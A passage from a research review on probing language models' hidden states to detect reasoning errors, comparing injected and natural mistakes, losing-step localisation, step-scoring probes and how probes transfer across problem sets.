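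The grading adds more noise because an answer counts as correct if it is within 1% of the true value. If the first step should give 240 and the trace has 241, tripling it gives 723 instead of 720, which passes. The trace then counts as a recovery even though the model carried the error to the end. This may partly explain why the injected errors lowered accuracy so little. Qwen3-4B without thinking solved 25 clean problems and 24 corrupted ones.

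Goel and colleagues trained their probe only to detect errors, not to predict wrong final answers. Its near-chance results are therefore little evidence about whether the hidden states contain information about the outcome. Probes trained on final answers, such as the one by Yuan and colleagues, do predict failure, though partly by recognizing hard problems. Goel and colleagues' probe fired on 96 to 100% of the corrupted traces, so whether it fires can't single out the traces that will fail. The share of steps on which it fires can't either. It is therefore believable that this probe detects errors without predicting failure, though the study is too small to measure that difference well.

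### Why accuracy collapsed in thinking mode

Turning on thinking mode lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%, while the probe's detection AUROC barely changed. Goel and colleagues write that long reasoning widens the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs. But the probe reads the prompt before the model writes anything, and both modes use the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so we should expect little change in the AUROC.

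A token limit is a more likely cause of the collapse. The thinking traces averaged 89.5 tokens, whereas the same model averaged 2,407 on GSM8K in *ThinkBrake* (2025). In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B with a limit of 256 tokens solved 18.0% of GSM8K problems in thinking mode and 87.5% without it. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and the few that finished were all correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also attributes most of the accuracy that Qwen3 models lost in thinking mode to the token limit, and Kirin found the same problem in his own data.

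A limit would explain why thinking mode also lowered accuracy on clean problems, from 29.1% to 12.8%. It doesn't by itself explain why the model did so much worse on corrupted problems than on clean ones. Perhaps the wrong number makes the model write more before it answers, or perhaps the script takes that number from an unfinished trace as the answer. Reading the cut-off traces would show why.

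### Three ways of acting on the detector

Goel and colleagues also intervened whenever the probe's score crossed the cut-off, up to three times per trace, using one of three methods. The first added an instruction to recheck the work. The second had the model replace the previous step with a new version. The third, branch-and-pick, sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest error score.

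| Kind of error | Traces | Recheck instruction | Rewrite the previous step | Branch-and-pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operator | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| All | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

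*Answers rescued / answers broken for Qwen2.5-3B. The last row adds up the published counts.*

On Llama 3.1 8B, branch-and-pick rescued four answers and broke none. Goel and colleagues prefer it because it does the least harm, although rewriting the previous step had a slightly larger net gain on Qwen2.5-3B (five answers, against three for branch-and-pick). None of these differences is reliable, since a split as lopsided as four to none would occur one time in eight even if rescues and breakages were equally likely. The abstract states that the recheck instruction breaks answers about as often as it rescues them, but in the table it neither broke nor rescued any on Qwen2.5-3B.

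After the model rewrote the previous step, the probe fired on only 32 to 39% of the traces, but accuracy didn't rise by a corresponding amount. The researchers take this as evidence that the state the probe reads doesn't directly cause the wrong answers. That may be true, but the model fails about three quarters of the clean problems, so it will often fail even after the error is removed.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

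If models often recover from errors in their context, a detected error is a weak predictor of a wrong final answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, by Hoang Phan and colleagues, gives the highest recovery rates. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a reasoning model's thinking trace, ending with an arithmetic error. The model being tested continued the thinking and then wrote a separate final answer.

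In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected error was 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model continued from this error and reached $20 at the end of its thinking. In its final answer, the model calculated 3 + 4 = 7, subtracted that from 16 and gave the correct answer of $18, without mentioning the earlier result.

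On GSM8K, the three R1-distilled models recovered silently from the error in 55 to 78% of cases and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. On MATH, they recovered silently in 41 to 59% of cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error within its thinking, doing so in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH cases. It recovered silently in 20.1% of GSM8K cases.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported this behavior before Phan and colleagues, who call it hidden self-correction and consider it undocumented before their work. Yee, Li and colleagues altered numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, let the models continue, and read the results by hand. They found many right answers with no mention of the error.

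The new study tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the models had memorized the answers, since GSM8K is public, so the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. The second was that the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again from scratch. To test this, the researchers hid the question from the model or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". In another variant, they ended the thinking immediately after the error.

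| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | Answer refers to the thinking | Thinking closed after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

*Share of GSM8K cases with a wrong thinking trace and a right final answer.*

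The rewritten problems make memorized answers an unlikely explanation. The test with the hidden question is less convincing, because the trace still contains the 16 eggs, the 3, the 4 and the price, and the model can copy those numbers into its answer and redo the sums. In the published example with the question hidden, the final answer does this and gets 7. The model could have reached 7 just by writing "3 + 4 =" again, without having noticed that 6 was wrong. The last column also fits this reading, because a model without a finished wrong solution to rely on has to work the problem out in its answer.

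The study's probes can't show whether a detected error predicts a wrong final answer, because they use hidden states averaged over the tokens of that answer. One probe separated recovered from unrecovered cases with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K, but by then the text already contains the right or wrong result, so the probe isn't predicting it. Another learned to tell recovered cases from clean ones almost perfectly, but it also classified 64 to 68% of the unrecovered cases as recovered, so it seems to react partly to the corrupted trace itself. A probe at the end of the error, before the model continues, would give better evidence that the model registered it.

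### Injected errors and a model's own

Models recover much less often from their own errors than from injected ones. Without injection, the thinking was wrong and the final answer right on at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems. This figure understates recovery because it is a share of all problems, including the many where the thinking was correct. The 8-billion-parameter model's thinking was wrong on 17.5% of problems and it recovered on 1.9%, or about one in nine of those it got wrong. The other three models recovered between one time in twenty and one in eleven. These rates are still far below the 55 to 78% for injected errors.

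Part of the difference comes from the choice of problems. Injected errors occur mostly in problems the model can solve, while its natural failures occur mostly on problems that are hard for it. A second attempt at a hard problem is more likely to fail, whether or not the model detected the first error.

Recovery also depends on the kind of error. Yee and colleagues found that all three models recovered more often when a number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often from a miscopied number, which it could look up earlier in the text, and least often from a miscalculated number that appeared again later in the solution. A model's own mistake usually resembles the second kind, because the model goes on to use its own result. A study that injects large errors will therefore overstate how well models catch mistakes.

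Making the injected errors resemble natural ones doesn't solve the problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training traces contained injected errors, each followed by an announcement of the mistake and the correct step. They then cut traces off right after an error and checked whether the model announced it. Some of these errors were injected, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained only on clean traces.

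On Sudoku, the Qwen model reported 94% of the injected errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma's rate fell from 83% for injected errors to 20% for natural ones. The Qwen model still reported 78% of the natural errors in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the injected ones. In a quarter of the uncorrected cases, it repeated the original mistake. Yet the injected errors covered almost all the natural ones. When the researchers sampled 10,000 injected errors at the point where a model had made a multiplication mistake, the sample included that exact mistake at least 95% of the time.

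The most likely reason is that an injected 3 + 4 = 6 conflicts with what the model would have computed, while its own error matches that computation. If a model gets 6 whenever it adds 3 and 4, its hidden states may contain no 7 to compare the 6 with. Some natural errors are closer to injected ones, because a model that samples its words at random sometimes writes a number it considered unlikely. Models' blind spot for their own text also contributes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models caught a measurable share of the natural errors they had missed in their own text once a user presented the same errors.

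Injected errors are still useful for testing whether a model's hidden states respond to a mistake at a known place, and whether the model then mentions it. But measuring how often a model registers its own mistakes requires natural errors with step labels, preferably sorted by whether the model repeats the mistake when it redoes the step.

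## Finding the step that went wrong

A probe on a whole trace can show that the answer is probably wrong, but a model writing a critique usually has to identify the wrong step. To show that the model registered an error it didn't report in its critique, a researcher needs a probe that locates that step. The location also matters for repair, because the model has to restart from before the mistake.

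### The first invalid step and the losing step

"The step that went wrong" can mean either the first invalid step or the losing step. The first invalid step is the earliest step whose reasoning doesn't hold. The ProcessBench annotators marked this step, and a careful reader can find it in the text. The losing step is the point after which the model almost never recovers, however many times it continues from there. Researchers have to sample continuations to find it, because it depends on what this particular model would write next.

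Subhnil and colleagues, who call it the PIT step, define it through the rollout rate. For each step they take the highest rollout rate at that step or any later one in the trace:

best reachable value at step t = max(rollout rate at t, t + 1, …, last step)

The losing step is the first step where this value is 0.1 or lower. A step with one success in 16 continuations (0.0625) meets this threshold, but a step with one success in 8 (0.125) does not.

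Here is how it works on the bandage problem, whose answer is 35 if 94 bandages remain. The example uses made-up rollout rates for 8 continuations from each step.

| Step | What the model writes | Rollout rate | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet, only the problem | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 | Sets up (x − 16 + 100) − 25 = 94 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2 | Simplifies the left side to x + 44 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
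| 3 | Solves x + 44 = 94 and gets x = 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Puts 50 into the original expression, gets 109 and notices that it isn't 94 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Checks 50 + 44 = 94 instead and decides that 50 was right | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Answers 50 | 0 | 0 |

The first invalid step is step 2, which contains the wrong sum. The losing step is step 5, because the check at step 4 gave the model a good chance to recover. The quick way to find the losing step is to find the last step with a rate above 0.1, here step 4, and take the next one.

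Another rule, which Subhnil and colleagues take from work by Setlur and colleagues, picks the first step with the lowest rollout rate. That would be step 3. On real traces, this rule picked the losing step only 15% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 13% for Qwen3-8B, even though both are computed from the same rollouts.

The losing step also depends on chance. If one of the 8 continuations from step 6 had succeeded, the success rate there would be 0.125 and the trace would have no losing step. When the true chance of recovery is 5%, at least one of 8 continuations succeeds about a third of the time.

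A step that leads to a wrong answer can still be valid, for example when a model chooses a sound approach that it can't carry out. A critique that approves that step is correct.

### Three kinds of failure

Subhnil and colleagues sampled four traces per problem from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both in thinking mode, for nearly all of 35,854 hard mathematics problems, then ran rollouts on every trace with a wrong answer. Their steps are at least 400 tokens long, so the whole bandage solution would fit into one. The wrong traces fall into three kinds according to the best reachable value. In some, the problem was beyond the model from the start. Others became unrecoverable at one step, and the rest were recoverable throughout.

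| Kind of failure | Best reachable value | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed by the probe, 4B | Missed by the probe, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 0.1 or lower from the start | 56% | 53% | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Lost at one step | Falls to 0.1 or lower partway | 39% | 38% | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Recoverable throughout | Above 0.1 at every step | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

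*Some of the shares are derived from published counts.*

So only about four in ten wrong traces have a losing step to find. The last two columns show results for the final-answer probe described in earlier sections. The probe misses a wrong trace if its estimated chance of a right answer is 0.5 or more at the last step.

The high miss rates come partly from that cut-off. Only 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence before it puts the chance of a right answer below one half. But the cut-off doesn't explain why the probe misses lost traces so much more often than recoverable ones. After Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a lost trace than a recoverable one at 8B. At 4B the gap was only 3.7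 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set.

This may be because the probe mostly detects when the model's answer is unsettled. In a lost trace, nearly every continuation ends in a wrong answer, so the answer is settled, and a settled wrong answer may look much like a settled right one. In a recoverable trace, some continuations still reach the right answer, which suggests that the answer is unsettled. If this explanation is right, a final-answer probe works worst on traces where the model is most consistently wrong.

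The hidden states contain information that separates lost traces from recoverable ones. At 8B, the final-answer probe gave the lost trace a higher chance of being right than the recoverable one in 76% of pairs. A probe trained on rollout rates did so in only 40%. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that the training target causes this reversal, since rollout rates near the end of a trace are low for lost traces by definition.

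They also tried to distinguish problems the model couldn't solve from those where its reasoning went wrong at one step, which would show whether going back to an earlier step is worth trying. Their classifier used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one component of a model using mostly zero values, so that they are easier to interpret. It reached an AUROC of 0.721 at 8B, against 0.666 for the best baseline without hidden states. At 4B it reached 0.667 against 0.618, just short of the 0.05 lead they required. The same classifier on ordinary hidden states did worse than the baseline at both sizes.

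### Pointing at the losing step

Losing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A rule that knows only the length of the trace can therefore do fairly well:

predicted step = round(f × (number of steps − 1))

The researchers fit the fraction f on other problems. If f is 0.75, for example, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace. They count a prediction as a hit if it is within two steps of the losing step.

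A "pointer probe", a small transformer trained on 8,971 lost traces from the 4B model, takes the hidden states of a finished trace and gives each step a probability of being the losing one. On 2,289 lost traces from other problems, its hit rate was 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe beat the rule in none of 10 runs, five random starts for each of two training variants.

That count makes the probe look worse than it is. The difference of 0.6 points has an interval from −2.6 to +1.4, so the probe and the rule are about level. Scores also vary so much between runs that the probe probably scored slightly above the rule in at least one. If so, the count includes only leads too large to be chance.

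Other results suggest that the pointer probe picks up something besides length. In about a third of the traces in each run, only one of the two methods found the step, and each method did so about equally often. In one training variant, the probe also learned to name the kind of failure, with rare kinds given more weight. Averaging the five probes from that variant beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). When all kinds had equal weight, the average led by only 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

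Other probes did worse. At 8B, the only probe tested for location was one that predicted rollout rates. Its hit rate was 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule, and its estimates of the rollout rates were less accurate than predicting zero everywhere. The final-answer probe's score also barely changed at the losing step. At 8B it was 3.5 points lower there than at other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. At 4B, the difference from steps in a similar position disappeared.

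Subhnil and colleagues give two reasons why the hidden states may hold more information about the mistake's location than these probes found. One is that, as described earlier, the probes read each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early, possibly before the mistake. This probably blurred the signal without removing it, because every step has at least 400 tokens, so the reading is at most about one step early, and the scoring allows an error of two steps.

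The other reason, which they consider more important, is noise in the labels. They assigned some losing steps from as few as 4 continuations per point. One set of rollouts labelled 815 traces as lost at one step, and a second set labelled 84 of those as a different kind of failure. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe could score against such labels. The rollouts also stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could run to about 16,000. A continuation that needed more tokens presumably counted as a failure, so some problems labelled as beyond the model may have only needed longer solutions.

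A binary search for the point where recovery stops found the step within two places in 80.4% of cases, apparently far better than any probe, using rollouts from an average of 6.6 points per trace. But the search used the same stored rollout rates that had defined the losing steps, so the 80.4% measures how well a few of those rates reproduce the label from all of them. A fair comparison would need fresh rollouts, which would take a lot of compute. With 4 to 8 continuations at each point, a search takes about 26 to 53 continuations per trace.

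### Scoring every step

Other researchers have had more success with an easier task, scoring each step as right or wrong. This is usually done with a process reward model, a separate language model trained to grade the steps of a solution from the text. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025; published at ACL 2026) replaces it with a probe of fewer than 10 million parameters. The probe takes the hidden states from all layers at every token of a step, passes them through a small transformer, averages the results over the step and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

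For training, they sampled three traces for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. A language model that was given the correct final answer then labelled every step. In one version the labeller was DeepSeek-R1, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of mathematics steps. In the other, the model that wrote the traces labelled its own steps.

They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and the area is the average precision as the cut-off is loosened until the detector flags every wrong step. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of all steps that are wrong, so the baseline varies between data sets.

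| Detector for Qwen3-8B's steps | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Best process reward model (7 billion parameters) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe on hidden states, trained on the model's own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

P(True) barely beats guessing, so whatever the hidden states contain about single steps doesn't show up when the model is asked whether a step is true. This is the kind of gap between internal information and reports that this field looks for, but the comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples and P(True) did not.

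The comparison with reward models gives less support to the idea of a hidden signal. Using only the text, the best reward model scored slightly higher than the probe on mathematics, so a good enough model can find these errors without the hidden states. In an earlier version of the paper, Ni and colleagues raised the best reward model's score on MATH from 0.586 to 0.613 by adding a probe on attention weights and token probabilities, so the probe caught some errors that the reward model missed.

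The probe is reported to match models up to 810 times larger, but that figure is based only on the probe's own parameters. The probe also needs hidden states from the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the trace. Getting them takes almost no extra computation when that model has just generated the text, but a researcher who wants to grade someone else's solution has to run the large model too.

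Ni and colleagues report on their project page that a linear probe scored 0.509 overall, compared with 0.604 for the full probe. The linear score is well above chance, so a linear probe can read much of the signal. The difference between the scores may come from the full probe's own computation.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, examined how the model computes a step instead of its hidden states. They replaced one type of component in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders. For each step, they traced backwards from the model's output to find the transcoder features and input tokens that influenced it most. This gave them a graph with features and tokens as nodes, linked by the strength of their influence. They then trained boosted decision trees to classify each step as right or wrong from summary numbers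 for its graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

They tested it on generated arithmetic and Boolean logic problems, where a program could check each step, and on GSM8K, where a larger Llama model labelled the steps and the researchers reviewed many of the labels by hand.

| Steps from | Graph classifier | Best measure from output probabilities | Linear probe on hidden states |
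|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

*AUROC for detecting wrong steps by Llama 3.1 8B.*

The last column contrasts sharply with the 0.997 that Goel and colleagues' linear probe reached on the same model. They tested errors injected into arithmetic, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested the model's own errors. The gap fits the earlier argument that a model's own mistakes are harder to find in its hidden states. But the studies also differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues had few errors to train on (0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong), and they averaged the hidden states over each step.

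The graph classifier is a research tool, not a practical checker. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones. It also takes a lot of compute to run, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and it transfers poorly to other tasks, reaching only 0.57 on GSM8K when trained on arithmetic.

The method's advantage is that it can suggest why a step failed. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied 14 by 7 too early, getting 98. Although 14 × 7 does equal 98, it was the wrong step to take. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They present this and one other repaired error as a proof of concept.

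### Do the different targets explain the different results?

It is plausible that probes can find invalid steps but not losing steps, because an invalid step is visible in the text, while a losing step depends on continuations that the model hasn't written. Noise in the rollouts also makes the losing-step label harder to learn.

But Ni and Zhao pooled steps from many traces and measured how well their detectors' scores ranked them, rather than testing whether the detectors could pick out the wrong step within a trace. A detector can do well on this measure by recognizing hard problems, without locating the mistake in the trace.

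In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) built two detectors to find the first invalid step in a reasoning trace. Both use last-layer hidden states averaged over each step, and both flag the first step whose score crosses a cut-off. The teacher detector uses labels showing which steps are correct, even at test time. It measures how far each step lies from the average of the trace's correct steps and how sharply the hidden states move from one step to the next. The student detector is a small recurrent network trained on the labels and the teacher's scores, and it needs only the hidden states at test time.

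| Detector on ProcessBench | AUROC for scoring steps | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with step labels at test time | 0.910 | 68.7% |
| Student | 0.750 | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 | 24.4% |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.571 | 46.3% |

The student ranks steps much better than entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens, but it locates fewer first errors. Its 34.4% is also about what a detector that never flags anything would get if correct solutions count in the accuracy, since about a third of ProcessBench solutions contain no error. The student's first-error result conflicts with Alvarez and Baheri's claim that both their detectors beat the baselines on data like their training data.

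A step's position in the trace may explain some of the student's higher AUROC. Alvarez and Baheri label every step after the first error as wrong, so wrong steps come late. In a six-step trace whose first error is step 4, a detector that scored each step by its number would rank all the wrong steps above the right ones. Alvarez and Baheri don't report such a baseline, and the length rule in the study by Subhnil and colleagues shows how strong one can be.

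The teacher's high scores are weak evidence that the signal exists, because the labels leak into its measurements. If the first error is at step 2, step 1 is the only correct step, so it equals the average of the correct steps and its distance from that average is zero. With more correct steps the effect is smaller, but each one still pulls the average towards itself, so even random numbers would show some separation.

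The student located 92.9% of first errors on PRM800K, a large collection of human-labelled solution steps, compared with 68.8% for a linear probe. When the researchers trained it on their other data sets instead, the figure fell to 9.7%, so it had probably learned something specific to PRM800K.

The target is therefore only part of the explanation. On ProcessBench, a probe was no better than a simple measure at locating the first invalid step, much as the pointer probe failed with the losing step. How researchers score the detector matters at least as much, and Ni and Zhao succeeded at ranking pooled steps. None of the four studies separated the two explanations by labelling the same traces both ways and training the same probe on each label.

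A test for unreported errors should ask a probe to find the first invalid step. The probe should have to distinguish that step from the others in the same trace and do better than a rule that uses only a step's position. The losing step is more useful for deciding how far back a model should go before trying again.

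## Testing a probe on new problems, subjects and kinds of error

Researchers rarely have step labels for the problems they want to study, so they often train the probe on other data. A probe trained this way can fail badly, as Alvarez and Baheri's student detector did on PRM800K. Tests of how well a probe generalizes fall into five levels, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | Example | What a pass shows |
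|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same set | Train on some GSM8K problems, test on others | The probe hasn't just memorized its training problems |
| A harder set | Train on GSM8K, test on competition problems | The signal survives a change in difficulty and in the share of wrong answers |
| A new kind of error | Train on wrong units and misplaced decimal points, test on wrong operators | The probe doesn't depend on what one kind of mistake looks like |
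| A new subject | Train on mathematics, test on logic puzzles | The signal isn't tied to calculation or to the wording of one kind of problem |
| Another model's solutions | Train on the model's own traces, test on a different model's | The signal concerns the solution, not just this model's habits when it writes |

Even the easiest test can include training data. In one analysis by Subhnil and colleagues, about two thirds of the test cases came from traces used to train their rollout-rate probe. The researchers also report scores on held-out problems alone, which better measure how the probe performs on new problems.

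A probe may pass these tests without detecting mistakes. Di Cicco's probe did well on new programming tasks before the model had written any code, when there was no mistake in the code to detect. Goel and colleagues' probe worked on kinds of error it had not been trained on, but every problem came from the same few templates.

### From school problems to competition problems

Zhang and colleagues tested their probes, which predict whether an intermediate answer is right, on the other collections. These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

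| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

*AUROC on each test set, with the expected calibration error in brackets.*

The GSM8K and MATH probes are almost interchangeable on GSM8K and MATH problems. The GSM8K probe falls to 0.69 on AIME, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on AIME. It falls to 0.56 on the logic puzzles, barely better than guessing.

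The logic probe, by contrast, scores higher on mathematics (0.74 to 0.81) than on its own kind of puzzle (0.67). A probe's score depends partly on the test set, and right and wrong answers to these logic puzzles seem hard to distinguish using the hidden states. For all six models in the study, the logic probe did better on MATH than the MATH probe did on logic. The GSM8K probe's 0.56 on logic should therefore be compared with the logic probe's 0.67, which makes the loss from transfer 0.11 rather than 0.26.

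The AIME column is less certain than the others because it is based on 323 answers to 30 problems. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues publish imply that only about 38 answers were right. The margin of error on an AUROC of 0.8 would be about ±0.09 if all the answers were independent, and it is probably wider because answers to the same problem are not. The probe trained on logic problems does transfer to AIME to some extent, but its lead of 0.01 over the probe trained on AIME is too small to be meaningful.

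The tables for the other five models apparently contain a copying error, since they give every model the same scores on its own training set, although the paper elsewhere reports more than 0.9 on AIME for one of them. The transfer scores do differ between models. For four of the five, transfer between GSM8K and MATH gave 0.82 to 0.90 in both directions. For QwQ-32B, the GSM8K probe scored 0.74 on MATH, and the MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer depends more on the model than on the probe. QwQ's results fit that hypothesis, as does the wide spread between models that Yuan and colleagues found on held-out problems.

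### How a probe keeps its ranking but loses its probabilities

The three transferred probes have calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME, although their AUROC there is 0.69 to 0.81. One cause is that a probe's probabilities reflect how common right answers were in its training data. About 71% of the answers in the GSM8K training data were right, compared with about 12% of the AIME test answers.

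Suppose a probe scores every answer either 0.95 or 0.33. On both an easy and a hard problem set, it gives 0.95 to 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Easy set (80 right, 20 wrong) | Hard set (20 right, 80 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored 0.95 | 72 | 18 |
| Wrong answers scored 0.95 | 4 | 16 |
| Right answers scored 0.33 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers scored 0.33 | 16 | 64 |
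| Share right among answers scored 0.95 | 95% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Accepting every answer that scores above 0.9 lets through 4 errors among 76 answers on the easy set and 16 among 34 on the hard set. The calibration error rises from about zero to 0.34, but the probe separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both sets.

The share of right answers can't be the whole explanation for Zhang and colleagues' results. In the logic probe's training data, 44% of the answers were right, which is closer to AIME's share than GSM8K's is, yet this probe has the worst calibration error of the three. Another possible cause is that hidden states for a new set differ from the old ones by a roughly constant amount. If this raises the sum inside σ by 2 for every answer, an answer with a sum of −1 goes from a score of σ(−1) = 0.27 to σ(1) = 0.73. The order of the answers doesn't change,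 so neither does the AUROC, but a cut-off of 0.5 now accepts an answer that it used to reject.

These two causes affect the comparison with a written critique differently. In the table above, the probe gives the low score to 10% of the right answers on both sets, so its false-flag rate stays the same. A constant shift changes that rate, so matching a probe's false-flag rate to a critique's on a new set requires some correct solutions from that set to reset the cut-off.

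Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on six of seven question sets and tested them on the remaining one, aiming to accept at most 30% of its wrong answers. With the default cut-off, the probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of the tests. Conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off using labelled cases held back from training, lowered the average to 25%, but the probes still accepted 47% or more in the worst fifth. A version that allows for differences between tasks met the target, accepting 9% of wrong answers on average, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the default cut-off.

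### From bare sums to word problems

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested a much narrower signal. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model wrote its answer. The model got 1.04% of 319,972 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 errors, so they trained detectors to predict only whether the first digit of the answer would be right.

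Three of their five detectors combine two probes. One predicts the digit the model is about to write, the other predicts the correct digit, and the detector signals an error if they differ. In the deeper layers, the hidden states for the different digits lie roughly on a circle, so some of the probes project the hidden state onto a plane and convert its angle into a digit:

digit = angle × 10 / 2π

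An angle of π, halfway round the circle, gives 5. Most detectors were more than 90% accurate on 800 sums chosen to balance right and wrong answers, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

Sun and colleagues applied the detectors, without further training, to GSM8K problems that need only addition. They put new three-digit numbers into the problems and had the model write every step as an equation in a fixed format. The detectors were right on about 85% of the 685 steps, about as good as detectors trained on those steps. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector reached 72% and the others 61 to 70%. The detectors in this second test were trained on sums with numbers of up to five digits. The scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test.

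This is good evidence that the model represents sums in much the same way inside and outside a word problem. But the calculation and the digit are the same in both settings, so only the surrounding text is new. The detectors also cover few of the ways the model can fail. In the fixed format, 94.1% of the correctly formatted equations were right, but the model solved only 29.6% of the problems, so wrong sums can explain only some of the failures. The rest presumably come from badly formatted steps and from adding the wrong numbers, which the detectors were not trained to catch.

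The result is also weak evidence that the model registers its errors, because a detector made of two probes compares the two digits outside the model, much like the small network in the earlier example that compared 44 with 59. The probes probably aren't doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues found that probes at layer 5 could already recover the digits of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but the correct result became readable only in much deeper layers. So the hidden state probably does contain information about the correct digit even when the model writes another one, but this doesn't show that the model ever compares the two.

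### New subjects

Researchers had warned that probes may not transfer to other subjects before the work on reasoning traces. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) probed four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten data sets, including trivia, mathematics, pronoun resolution and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes trained and tested on the same data set did well, especially on the tokens of the answer. On mathematics, a probe on those tokens reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.82 on the last token of the response. The probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than measures based on token probabilities, which need no training. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

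Azizian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with three other models. Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and for two sets of mathematics problems didn't transfer to other sets. Training on the six other sets together didn't fix this, and neither did a larger classifier built from 16 small networks. For each set, a weighted sum of the other six probes also performed worse than a probe trained on the set itself, so the direction that separates right from wrong answers in one subject can't be fully reproduced by combining the other six.

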